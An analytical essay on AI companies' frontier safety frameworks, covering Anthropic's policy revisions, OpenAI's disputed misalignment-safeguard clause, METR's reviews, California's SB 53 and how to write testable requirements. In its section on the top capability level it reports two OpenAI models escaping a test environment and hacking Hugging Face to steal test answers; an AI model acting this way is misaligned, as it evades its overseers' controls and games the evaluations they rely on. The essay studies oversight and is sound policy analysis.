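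OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, includes biology tests that compare models with human experts. One test has 350 questions about what went wrong in virology experiments, and every model that OpenAI compared beat the median expert's score of 22.1%. In another, models had to find and fix errors in 108 laboratory procedures, and every model scored below the median of 42% for scientists with doctorates. Neither test measures what a novice could achieve in a laboratory with the model's help.

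A laboratory trial could show that, but trials are slow. Anthropic supported a large one, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had become available by the time it ended. Slow trials are better at establishing danger than at ruling it out. Suppose a trial takes nine months and the company releases a model every three months. A finding that the tested model gave novices little help wouldn't show that the three newer models are safe, but a finding that it helped a great deal would still be informative, since the newer models are probably at least as capable. A faster trial would reduce the uncertainty, but assessors would still have to agree on what counts as "significant" help.

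### What version 3.0 replaced

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy was to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer commits to following the industry recommendations if other companies don't. It now publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. It keeps part of its old commitment, with conditions. If Anthropic develops a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon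 have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions are met.

Anthropic's main defence is that the danger depends on what all developers do, so if a careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. Its other reasons have little to do with how the thresholds are worded. Anthropic says that governments have been slow to act and that one company may be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. It cites a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which describes the highest level of security against model theft as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in a way that made compliance easy, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

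One objection is that a pause that depends on competitors fails when competition is fiercest, which is also when managers are under the most pressure to release. The "strong argument" standard is also vaguer than a list of required safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what good risk assessment is, and would prefer outside bodies to judge whether each company's argument is adequate.

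Anthropic has kept revising the wording of its safety policy, reaching version 3.4 less than five months after version 3.0. One revision removed an ambiguity in a threshold for automated research. Version 3.0 referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. According to Anthropic, readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the progress of AI systems or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 specified the progress of AI systems.

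The current version includes a worked example in which, in a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling researchers' productivity might not double the pace at which methods improve, and even if it did, the gain would be only 3 × 9 = 27. Someone who mistook doubled productivity for doubled progress could therefore declare the threshold crossed much too early.

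The threshold is still vague in other ways. For example, Anthropic has to find it plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation and not to more staff or computing power.

### OpenAI's disputed clause

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the High threshold but couldn't rule out that it did.

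In one of OpenAI's tests, the model broke into simulated computer networks in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for the previous Codex model. A scenario counted as passed if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. The threshold is about "reasonably hardened targets", but these networks lacked the defences and monitoring that such targets have. The model solved none of a separate set of multi-stage attacks run by Irregular, an outside security laboratory. OpenAI said that strong results on its own tests were necessary but not sufficient for a High rating.

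The argument that followed concerned the safeguards, not the rating. The entry for High cybersecurity in the *Preparedness Framework* has three columns, which in shortened form contain the following:

| Capability | Associated risk | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations | More cyberattacks. Also, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model able to bypass OpenAI's controls could undermine its ability to manage every other risk | Security controls, safeguards against misuse, and safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" |

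Misalignment means that a model acts against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving its testers. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed OpenAI had broken its own commitment. The group thought a High rating for cyber capability was enough to require the safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model with that rating also had long-range autonomy, which it believed this model lacked. OpenAI had already called its wording "ambiguous" in the system card and promised to make the intended meaning more explicit in future versions.

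Each reading has some support in the text. The safeguards column has no condition about autonomy, which favours the Midas Project's reading. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI also proposes a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that has long-range autonomy and a High rating in any category, so the cybersecurity entry would add little if it too applied only to autonomous models. But OpenAI describes the safeguards as specific to the risk in the middle column, and the only misalignment risk described there depends on autonomy.

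At least one outsider had apparently read the entry as the Midas Project did, well before anyone had a reason to argue about it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, described cybersecurity as the only category that triggered these safeguards and did not mention autonomy. This is weak evidence, since a short description can easily leave out a condition. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him, according to Nolan.

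The choice of interpretation mattered because OpenAI hadn't built safeguards that would satisfy the stricter one. It monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged in the system card that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the safety of internal deployment.

### Two ways of treating uncertainty

Under OpenAI's reading, the remaining question was whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no robust test or defined threshold for this, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. Some evidence in the system card suggests at least partial autonomy. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours, and OpenAI thought the network tests suggested better "long-horizon autonomy". Neither observation shows that the model could have carried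 out a serious attack unaided.

OpenAI treated the model as having High cyber capability because it couldn't rule that out, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy even though it had no definitive test for that. These decisions are consistent if the evidence for autonomy really was much weaker. But the outcome depended more on who had to prove what than on the meaning of "autonomy", and the clause had no rule about the burden of proof.

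The dispute mattered legally because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

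### When a model reached the top level

The same clause came up again in July, after two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and the other was an unreleased, more capable model. They reportedly worked on their own for days. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the Midas Project's founder, who asked where the misalignment safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy.

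Several experts also thought the models had reached Critical. A model can meet that threshold in either of two ways:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when somebody gives it only a general goal.

The Midas Project's founder thought a plain reading of the threshold covered the hack, but told Nolan that "all severity levels" was open to dispute. For example, the phrase might require a flaw that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. That objection applies only to the first route to the threshold. On the second, people could still disagree about whether the attack was novel and whether Hugging Face was a hardened target. OpenAI didn't say whether the models met the threshold.

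OpenAI's 2025 framework did not specify what safeguards would meet its standard for a Critical model. It required the company to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified them. OpenAI expected to update the framework before a model reached that level.

On 7 August OpenAI determined that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a forthcoming model that had no part in the hack. It described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). After the hack, it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, while smaller-scale work continued. It also required stricter isolation and monitoring, and estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

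OpenAI published *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September, four days after restarting the large training run. It now rated Astra Critical, after experts had watched the model find unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release.

Whether this counts as halting development depends on when the duty to halt began. If it began when OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical capability, continuing to work on Astra appears to conflict with it, unless OpenAI had already specified its new standard. If it began only when OpenAI confirmed the rating, new safeguards were already in place. In either case, OpenAI was working out what a Critical model needed while preparing to release one.

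The framework affected what OpenAI did, since the company delayed valuable work and spent a lot on monitoring. But the hack had also given OpenAI a strong reason to do both, so the framework was not the only cause.

OpenAI also moved towards what its critics had wanted. In August it said it would revise the Preparedness Framework, a change that Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described as a rewrite. In September it said that a highly capable model needed protection against misaligned actions during internal development as well as after release. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, has a separate part on testing and monitoring models that the company's own staff use. These changes don't settle which reading of the February clause was right.

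### Four kinds of failure

The two companies' difficulties had different causes, and better wording would fix only some of them:

| Failure | Examples | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous condition | Whether a High cyber rating alone requires misalignment safeguards; whether "two years of progress" refers to AI systems or researchers | The company chooses a reading and publishes it before a release depends on it |
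| Vague boundary | "Significantly help"; "reasonably hardened" | Someone with authority draws a line and gives examples on either side |
| Test that can't settle the question | Quick biology tests; simulated networks without defenders; substitute tests for autonomy | Better tests, or a rule for what to do when the result is unclear |
| Undefined later level | ASL-4 and above; safeguards for a Critical model | The company defines the level before a model is close to it |

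A vague threshold matters less when a model is far from it. Once experts had watched Astra break into well-defended systems, OpenAI no longer needed to know exactly where the Critical level began. But a company has to start preparing safeguards before a case is that clear, when the threshold is vague and test results are usually inconclusive.

When tests were inconclusive, Anthropic and OpenAI both assumed that the model had crossed the threshold, at least where the safeguards were manageable. Anthropic found the burden of ASL-3 safeguards reasonable, and OpenAI could release GPT-5.3-Codex with extra monitoring of its users. Halting development is a far greater burden, which gives a company a much stronger reason to wait for proof that a model is dangerous. Companies should therefore decide in advance how much doubt is enough to trigger a halt.

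## Can outsiders tell whether a company kept its commitments?

Governments have begun to rely on the promises in frontier safety frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework and follow it, including for models they use only internally. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) says it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws.

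SB 53 is fairly exact about the harm it is meant to prevent. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. But each company chooses its own capability thresholds, tests and safeguards, and decides how precisely to describe them.

This gives companies a reason to be vague, because a specific promise carries more legal risk. Suppose one developer promises to test whether each model can help people make biological weapons before releasing it, and another promises to test "as appropriate". If both release a model without testing it, the first has clearly broken its framework and could be fined, while the second can argue that no test was appropriate.

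A company may also set out its commitments in more than one document. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin of Encode that Anthropic wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the second document as necessary for flexibility. If only the weaker document has legal force, an outsider could show that the company broke its better-known policy and still have no legal violation to report.

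In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets listed criteria for risk management. They still decide how much risk is acceptable, but they must justify their decision to a regulator.

The White House Accord is voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported its signing in September 2026. The six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed dates for it in December. The first two columns of the table below come from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The third lists questions the wording leaves open.

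| Deadline | Commitment | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can stop a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What the auditor examines, and when the work must be finished |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Which controls, and how soon |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How high the minimum is |
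| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance | Who counts as independent, and whether the meeting takes place |

A journalist could check most of these five commitments by asking each company for a name or a document. But the commitments set exact dates without specifying the content clearly, so a company could keep all five and be no safer than before.

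### Scoring twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI examined what the frameworks commit companies to do. They scored 12 companies' frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and deliberately set a higher standard than AI companies currently meet. A firm promise ("we will") scored higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider").

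Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated the score a company would get by copying the best provision that any of the 12 companies had adopted on each criterion.

| Dimension | Median | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
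| Risk treatment (the safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

All 12 companies scored 10% or less on looking for dangers nobody has yet listed, which was among their lowest results. They all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and tended to use words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Their safeguards against losing control of a model were also poorly developed, and they mostly described research they hoped to do. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

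Stelling and colleagues conclude that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do, judge whether its plans are adequate, or tell whether it kept them. Most companies used phrases such as "as appropriate" for important actions like pausing development, and often left unclear who would make the final decision. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so if every company relaxed its safeguards a little, each could still say it was no worse than the others.

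Specific promises are easier to check, as the case of xAI shows. The company had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its model Grok 4 without a model card. Outsiders could see that the card was missing. An early draft of xAI's framework contained numerical capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cybersecurity. The final version, published in August 2025, dropped those thresholds, which left outsiders nothing to compare the model with.

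### How reliable the scores are

The boundaries between scores are also vague. A company earns 25% for a criterion it has "partially addressed" and 50% for one it has "moderately addressed". Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators could disagree about which label applies.

One researcher initially scored three of the four dimensions, and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team discussed them until few disagreements remained. This probably removed some mistakes, but a reviewer who sees a colleague's score isn't making an independent judgement. The two hospital teams that Shebl recruited also each reached a consensus, but their risk numbers were far apart. To measure inter-rater agreement, a second team would have to score the frameworks without seeing the first team's answers.

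A modest difference in strictness could change the ranking. If another scorer gave Google DeepMind 50% instead of 25% on a quarter of the criteria, and all criteria had equal weight, the company's total would rise from 20% to about 26% and it would move from fifth place to third. Putting Cohere ahead of Anthropic would take much more disagreement between scorers. The scores are therefore better evidence that the frameworks differ widely, and that all of them omit a lot, than evidence of which of two closely ranked frameworks is better.

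Other organisations have ranked the companies differently. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the website AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Much of that gap exists because SaferAI scored only the frameworks and AI Lab Watch also considered things like published safety research.

The researchers disclose that SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. G42 could have benefited even if the researchers didn't favour it, because a company advised by people who share the scorers' idea of good risk management will probably write a framework that scores well. The researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores, with quotations, so readers can at least check the scoring.

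These scores describe the frameworks as they stood in 2025, before Anthropic's version 3.0. They measure whether a framework includes a commitment, not how good the commitment is. A company could score highly for defining a threshold even if it set the threshold too high for any dangerous model to reach.

### Scoring what companies did

A company's framework can't show whether the company followed it. In their 2025 study *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of what companies had done. They turned eight commitments that companies had made to the Biden administration in 2023 into a detailed rubric, then scored 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was about 50%.

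Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. The average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Most companies may have neglected security, or they may have kept the details private, which a careful company might have good reason to do. Nobody can tell which without seeing what the companies haven't published. Outsiders faced the same difficulty with New York's hiring law.

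### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the evidence

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports with some access to unpublished material. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found that the evidence in the report was not enough to show this.

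Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. But by then Opus 4.6 had been in use for months, METR's own tests had found that the model couldn't do this kind of research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it could.

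METR reached a similarly mixed conclusion in October about a different danger, that a model might act against its developer's intentions when the stakes are high. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk as of July was probably low. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than that Anthropic's safeguards or training would have prevented it. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

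The most useful part of METR's review is its reason for agreeing that risk is low, because that reason determines how long the agreement will last. Someone might consider a supplier's accuracy tests for an AI system that reads X-rays worthless. They might still accept that the system is unlikely to hurt patients because the hospital only uses it to sort images for a radiologist. If the hospital then let the system make diagnoses, that person would have no grounds for calling it safe. Similarly, limited capability is a reason to trust the models that Anthropic had in July, but it gives little reassurance about much stronger ones.

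The wording of the claims also makes them hard to check. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that severe, undetected misalignment that is widespread in a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Unless such words come with numbers, readers will supply their own. One reader might take them to mean a 5% chance of misalignment and a 40% chance that the safeguards fail, for a combined risk of 2%. Another might think of 1% and 25%, for a combined risk of 0.25%. The first estimate is eight times as high as the second, but both readers could say they agreed with Anthropic.

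### What more access changed

The October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, but it included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed.

METR soon got much closer access to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August, studying how much AI had sped up the company's own research. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Their findings matter because Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on whether the pace of progress has doubled.

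The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report gave different impressions of the speed-up from AI. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that in the public version Anthropic reported a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but few readers would have guessed that it was so close to 2.

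After seeing the internal evidence, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low. But its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

Even with this much access, METR could go no further than "plausible". Bot Mutiny reports that METR used benchmark scores to estimate that progress was 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and called this judgement substantially uncertain. Most people would accept that 80% counts as "substantially attributable" to automation, as Anthropic's policy puts it, but a guess is weak evidence that a company has or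 hasn't crossed its own threshold.

The public can't check METR's reasoning either. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern, particularly for a company that wants the industry to slow down. METR could still share its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer who saw everything might have reached a different verdict.

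### Who checks the checker

A reader who can't see the evidence has to trust METR. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

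Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison is weak on authority, because a bank can't send its supervisor away. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review. It didn't use the veto or redact anything, and METR says its conclusions did not change while Anthropic was reviewing the text. But a reviewer who knows that a company can block publication may write more cautiously from the start.

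METR's record is evidence against the suggestion that it simply approves what Anthropic writes. It took no payment for the autumn assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and it has repeatedly published serious criticism. Gyges's point about authority would hold even if METR were perfectly independent, because an evaluator can tell the public that a report is inadequate but can't make the company write a better one.

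The auditors whom companies hire under the Accord may have less freedom than METR, since their clients will be paying them. None of the commitments that Stan lists specifies what auditors must examine, what access they get, or whether anyone else will see the results. Detailed rules would create more work for firms that sell audits, so their complaints about missing rules deserve some scepticism. But New York's bias auditors disagreed even though they had a prescribed metric, which is a good reason to take the problem seriously.

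Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it may be premature to talk about auditing because companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly verify or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies do publish results from alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests.

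Financial auditors check companies against existing accounting standards, but an AI auditor may have little to check against besides the company's own framework. If a company has promised to apply "appropriate" safeguards, the auditor can confirm that a committee met and declared them appropriate. Such an audit could easily become another form of symbolic compliance.

### The case for disclosure first

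There is a serious argument for passing vague laws early. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies disclose how they manage risk and what evidence they have. Public bodies can then verify the companies' claims, and legislators can use the findings to write better rules.

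Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards supports this approach. A legislature that doesn't yet know which biology test predicts real danger would probably choose a bad one, and companies would then have to keep running it. If each company chooses its own test, there are several attempts to learn from. SaferAI's results suggest that some of this learning is already possible. The best existing provisions combined would score three times the median, so a regulator could require many improvements that at least one company has already accepted.

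How much California learns will depend partly on how specific it requires companies to be. Singer and colleagues count the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how the state manages risk for years. Lawmakers will get very little evidence for a later law from a framework that contains only phrases like "as appropriate". A state could let a company choose its own test but still require it to name the test, the result that would concern it and what it would do next.

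Some of the report's contributors have since taken jobs with organisations with a stake in the outcome. One writer is at Anthropic, an adviser is at OpenAI, and another writer works for the California emergency services office, which receives incident reports under SB 53. This doesn't make the argument wrong, and the report presents the law as a first step that California will need to strengthen.

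Political support for the next step is less certain at the federal level. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the administration unveiled the Accord, the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Disclosure also gives legislators little to use if the most informative evidence stays secret. METR saw enough evidence at Anthropic to question whether a threshold had been crossed, but a legislator trying to write a better threshold would not have most of that evidence. California could reduce that problem by letting officials examine the redacted evidence in confidence, though they would need enough technical staff to understand it.

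## Writing a frontier safety requirement that can be tested

A requirement needs the ten parts below to replace "as appropriate" with something outsiders can check. They cover the decisions that any vague requirement leaves open, and others that caused trouble at AI companies, such as what to do about an unclear result.

| Part | What the writer has to settle | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
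| 1. Trigger | What makes the requirement apply | OpenAI and its critics disagreed about whether a High cybersecurity rating alone required safeguards against misalignment |
| 2. Scope | Which systems, users and situations it covers | Car safety specialists who had to imagine a pedestrian's speed arrived at different safety levels |
| 3. Measure | What to count | Twelve of 30 practitioners ran every fairness metric and were satisfied once some looked good |
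| 4. Test procedure | Who tests which version, and with what settings | 4.0% of attacks on shopping assistants succeeded, but 14.2% did when an AI helped the testers |
| 5. Threshold | What result is good enough | Engineers asked whether they needed 80% or 85%, and often nobody could tell them |
| 6. Rule for unclear results | What happens if the test doesn't settle the question | Anthropic's models entered a "zone of ambiguity" around its biology threshold |
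| 7. Responsible person | Who gives the verdict | Users of a fairness checklist didn't know who should decide whether an item was complete |
| 8. Deadline | When the work must be finished, and when to repeat it | OpenAI was still working out safeguards for a Critical model while preparing to release one |
| 9. Evidence kept | What a later reviewer can see | Researchers who found no bias audit couldn't tell whether a New York employer was breaking the law |
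| 10. Exceptions | Who can waive the requirement, and for how long | Anthropic replaced its policy's placeholder tests without an amendment, then acknowledged that a stricter reading required one |

The parts are listed in drafting order because later ones depend on earlier ones. For example, a threshold means little until the writer has fixed the test procedure, since a model's score depends on how it is tested.

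### One clause rewritten

The clause "safeguards shall be robust to misuse" doesn't specify which safeguards it covers, what counts as misuse or how often the safeguards may fail. For models that might help someone make a biological weapon, a company could replace it with the requirement below. The numbers are examples, and a company would have to justify its own.

1. Trigger: This clause applies to every model that the company has rated High in biology, and to every model for which it can't rule out that rating.
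2. Scope: It covers the model together with its filters and account checks, in every product that customers or employees can use. "Misuse" means obtaining any help on the company's list of prohibited biological assistance.
3. Measure: The failure rate is the share of prohibited requests that the system helps with. The company also counts how many legitimate requests the system refuses.
4. Test procedure: A team that did not build the safeguards draws 299 prohibited requests at random from a pool that the developers have never seen. It submits each request once, in a new session, to the exact version planned for release. Two biologists grade every answer separately, and a third settles disagreements. The team also submits 500 legitimate questions from working biologists. Outside specialists then spend 200 hours looking for ways around the safeguards.
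5. Threshold: The system passes if it helps with none of the 299 prohibited requests and refuses at most 25 of the 500 legitimate ones, and if the specialists find no method that works repeatedly.
6. Unclear results: One to six failures in the 299 trials is an unclear result, and seven or more is a fail. In both cases the company postpones the release and keeps all existing safeguards and access limits on. After an unclear result, the team may continue testing only under a plan that it wrote before the first trial.
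7. Responsible person: The head of safeguard testing, who does not report to the product team, signs the verdict. The chief executive can delay a release that she has approved, but can't approve one that she has refused.
8. Deadline: The team completes the test before release and before any change to the model or its safeguards reaches users. It repeats the test every six months.
9. Evidence kept: The company keeps the requests, answers, grades and software versions for five years and shows them to its outside auditor. It publishes the number of trials and failures.
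10. Exceptions: Only the board's safety committee can grant an exception, in writing and for at most 30 days. The company publishes the reason within a week.

The five-year period follows the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. A developer that redacts a safety document it has to publish must keep the unredacted information for five years. It must also describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction.

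Some vagueness remains, mainly in the list of prohibited help. A company can measure it by how often the two biologists' separate grades differ. If they differ often, the list needs rewriting. The company can find this out early by trying the clause on older models before adopting it.

The clause also requires much more work than the sentence it replaces. If each answer takes ten minutes to grade, grading 299 answers twice would take biologists about 100 hours.

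### Why 299 trials

The company in this example wants to show that the failure rate is below 1%, with 95% confidence. A system that fails 1% of the time gets through a single trial without failing 99% of the time. It gets through *n* independent trials with a probability of 0.99ⁿ. The company wants such a system to pass by luck at most 5% of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

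The smallest whole number that satisfies this is 299. The 95% means that a system at or above the limit would fail the test at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean that a system that passed has a 95% chance of being safe.

Requiring zero failures is hard on good systems. A system that fails only 0.1% of the time, ten times better than the limit, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. The company can allow one failure if it runs 473 trials. A system with a 1% failure rate then passes if it fails never or once, with a probability of

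0.99⁴⁷³ + 473 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴⁷² ≈ 0.0498

The longer test is just as strict at the limit, but the better system now passes 92% of the time. The company has to choose between the two tests before it starts testing.

Now suppose that a team runs 300 trials and sees two failures. The result is undetermined, even though the observed rate of 0.67% is below the 1% limit. A system with a true failure rate of 2.1% would produce two or fewer failures 5% of the time, and a system with a true rate of about 0.1% would produce two or more failures 5% of the time. These rates are the one-sided 95% bounds, and the limit lies between them, so the data fit both a system well inside the limit and one at twice the limit. Without a rule for this case, a manager who wants to call it a pass and the safety team could each claim that the test supported them.

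More testing can settle the question, but testers can't keep going until they get the answer they want. Suppose they plan 299 trials, see one failure, carry on to 473 and pass the system if it doesn't fail again. A system with a 1% failure rate would then have a 7.6% chance of passing, because it gets two chances. One solution is to plan two separate tests from the start and pass the system if it completes 368 trials without a failure in either one. Each test would pass a system with a 1% failure rate only 2.5% of the time, so the total stays below 5%.

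The calculation also depends on several assumptions:

- The trials are independent. If the 299 requests are rewordings of 30 basic ones, they may provide little more evidence than 30 trials, and 30 trials without a failure show only that the rate is below about 9.5%.
- The requests resemble those the system will receive after release.
- The graders recognise every failure. If they miss half, a pass shows only that the rate is below 2%.
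- The tested version is the one that users get.

Attackers who adapt break the first two assumptions. Instead of drawing requests at random, they learn from each refusal, concentrate on whatever came closest to working, and can repeat or share a method once they find one. Safeguards that fail on less than 1% of the requests in the pool might therefore fail almost every time against one determined person. Even an attacker who learned nothing would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts against a system that fails 1% of the time.

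This is why the clause adds 200 hours of searching by specialists. That search has no confidence level, so if it finds nothing, the company knows only that those specialists found nothing in that time.

### The case against precision

A common objection to numerical targets is that people improve the number instead of the system. Some practitioners who helped design the AI fairness checklist opposed targets for this reason, and a recent proposal for limits on AI development has the same problem.

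In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss is better. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures but described three drawbacks of loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, one was that a developer can change the loss through how it sets up the training or formats the evaluation.

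Vague requirements are even easier to game, because a manager can choose the least demanding reading. The sample clause makes gaming harder by using separate testers and requests that the developers haven't seen. The testers would have to replace those requests regularly, because developers could fix only the failures found in each round.

Another objection is that numerical thresholds become outdated. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a set of exam questions published in 2020. The best model at the time, GPT-3, scored 43.9%. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, and companies have since stopped reporting their MMLU results. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so there is little room left to improve. A threshold of 80% would have been too high for any model to meet in 2020, but by 2024 it would no longer have distinguished between the leading models.

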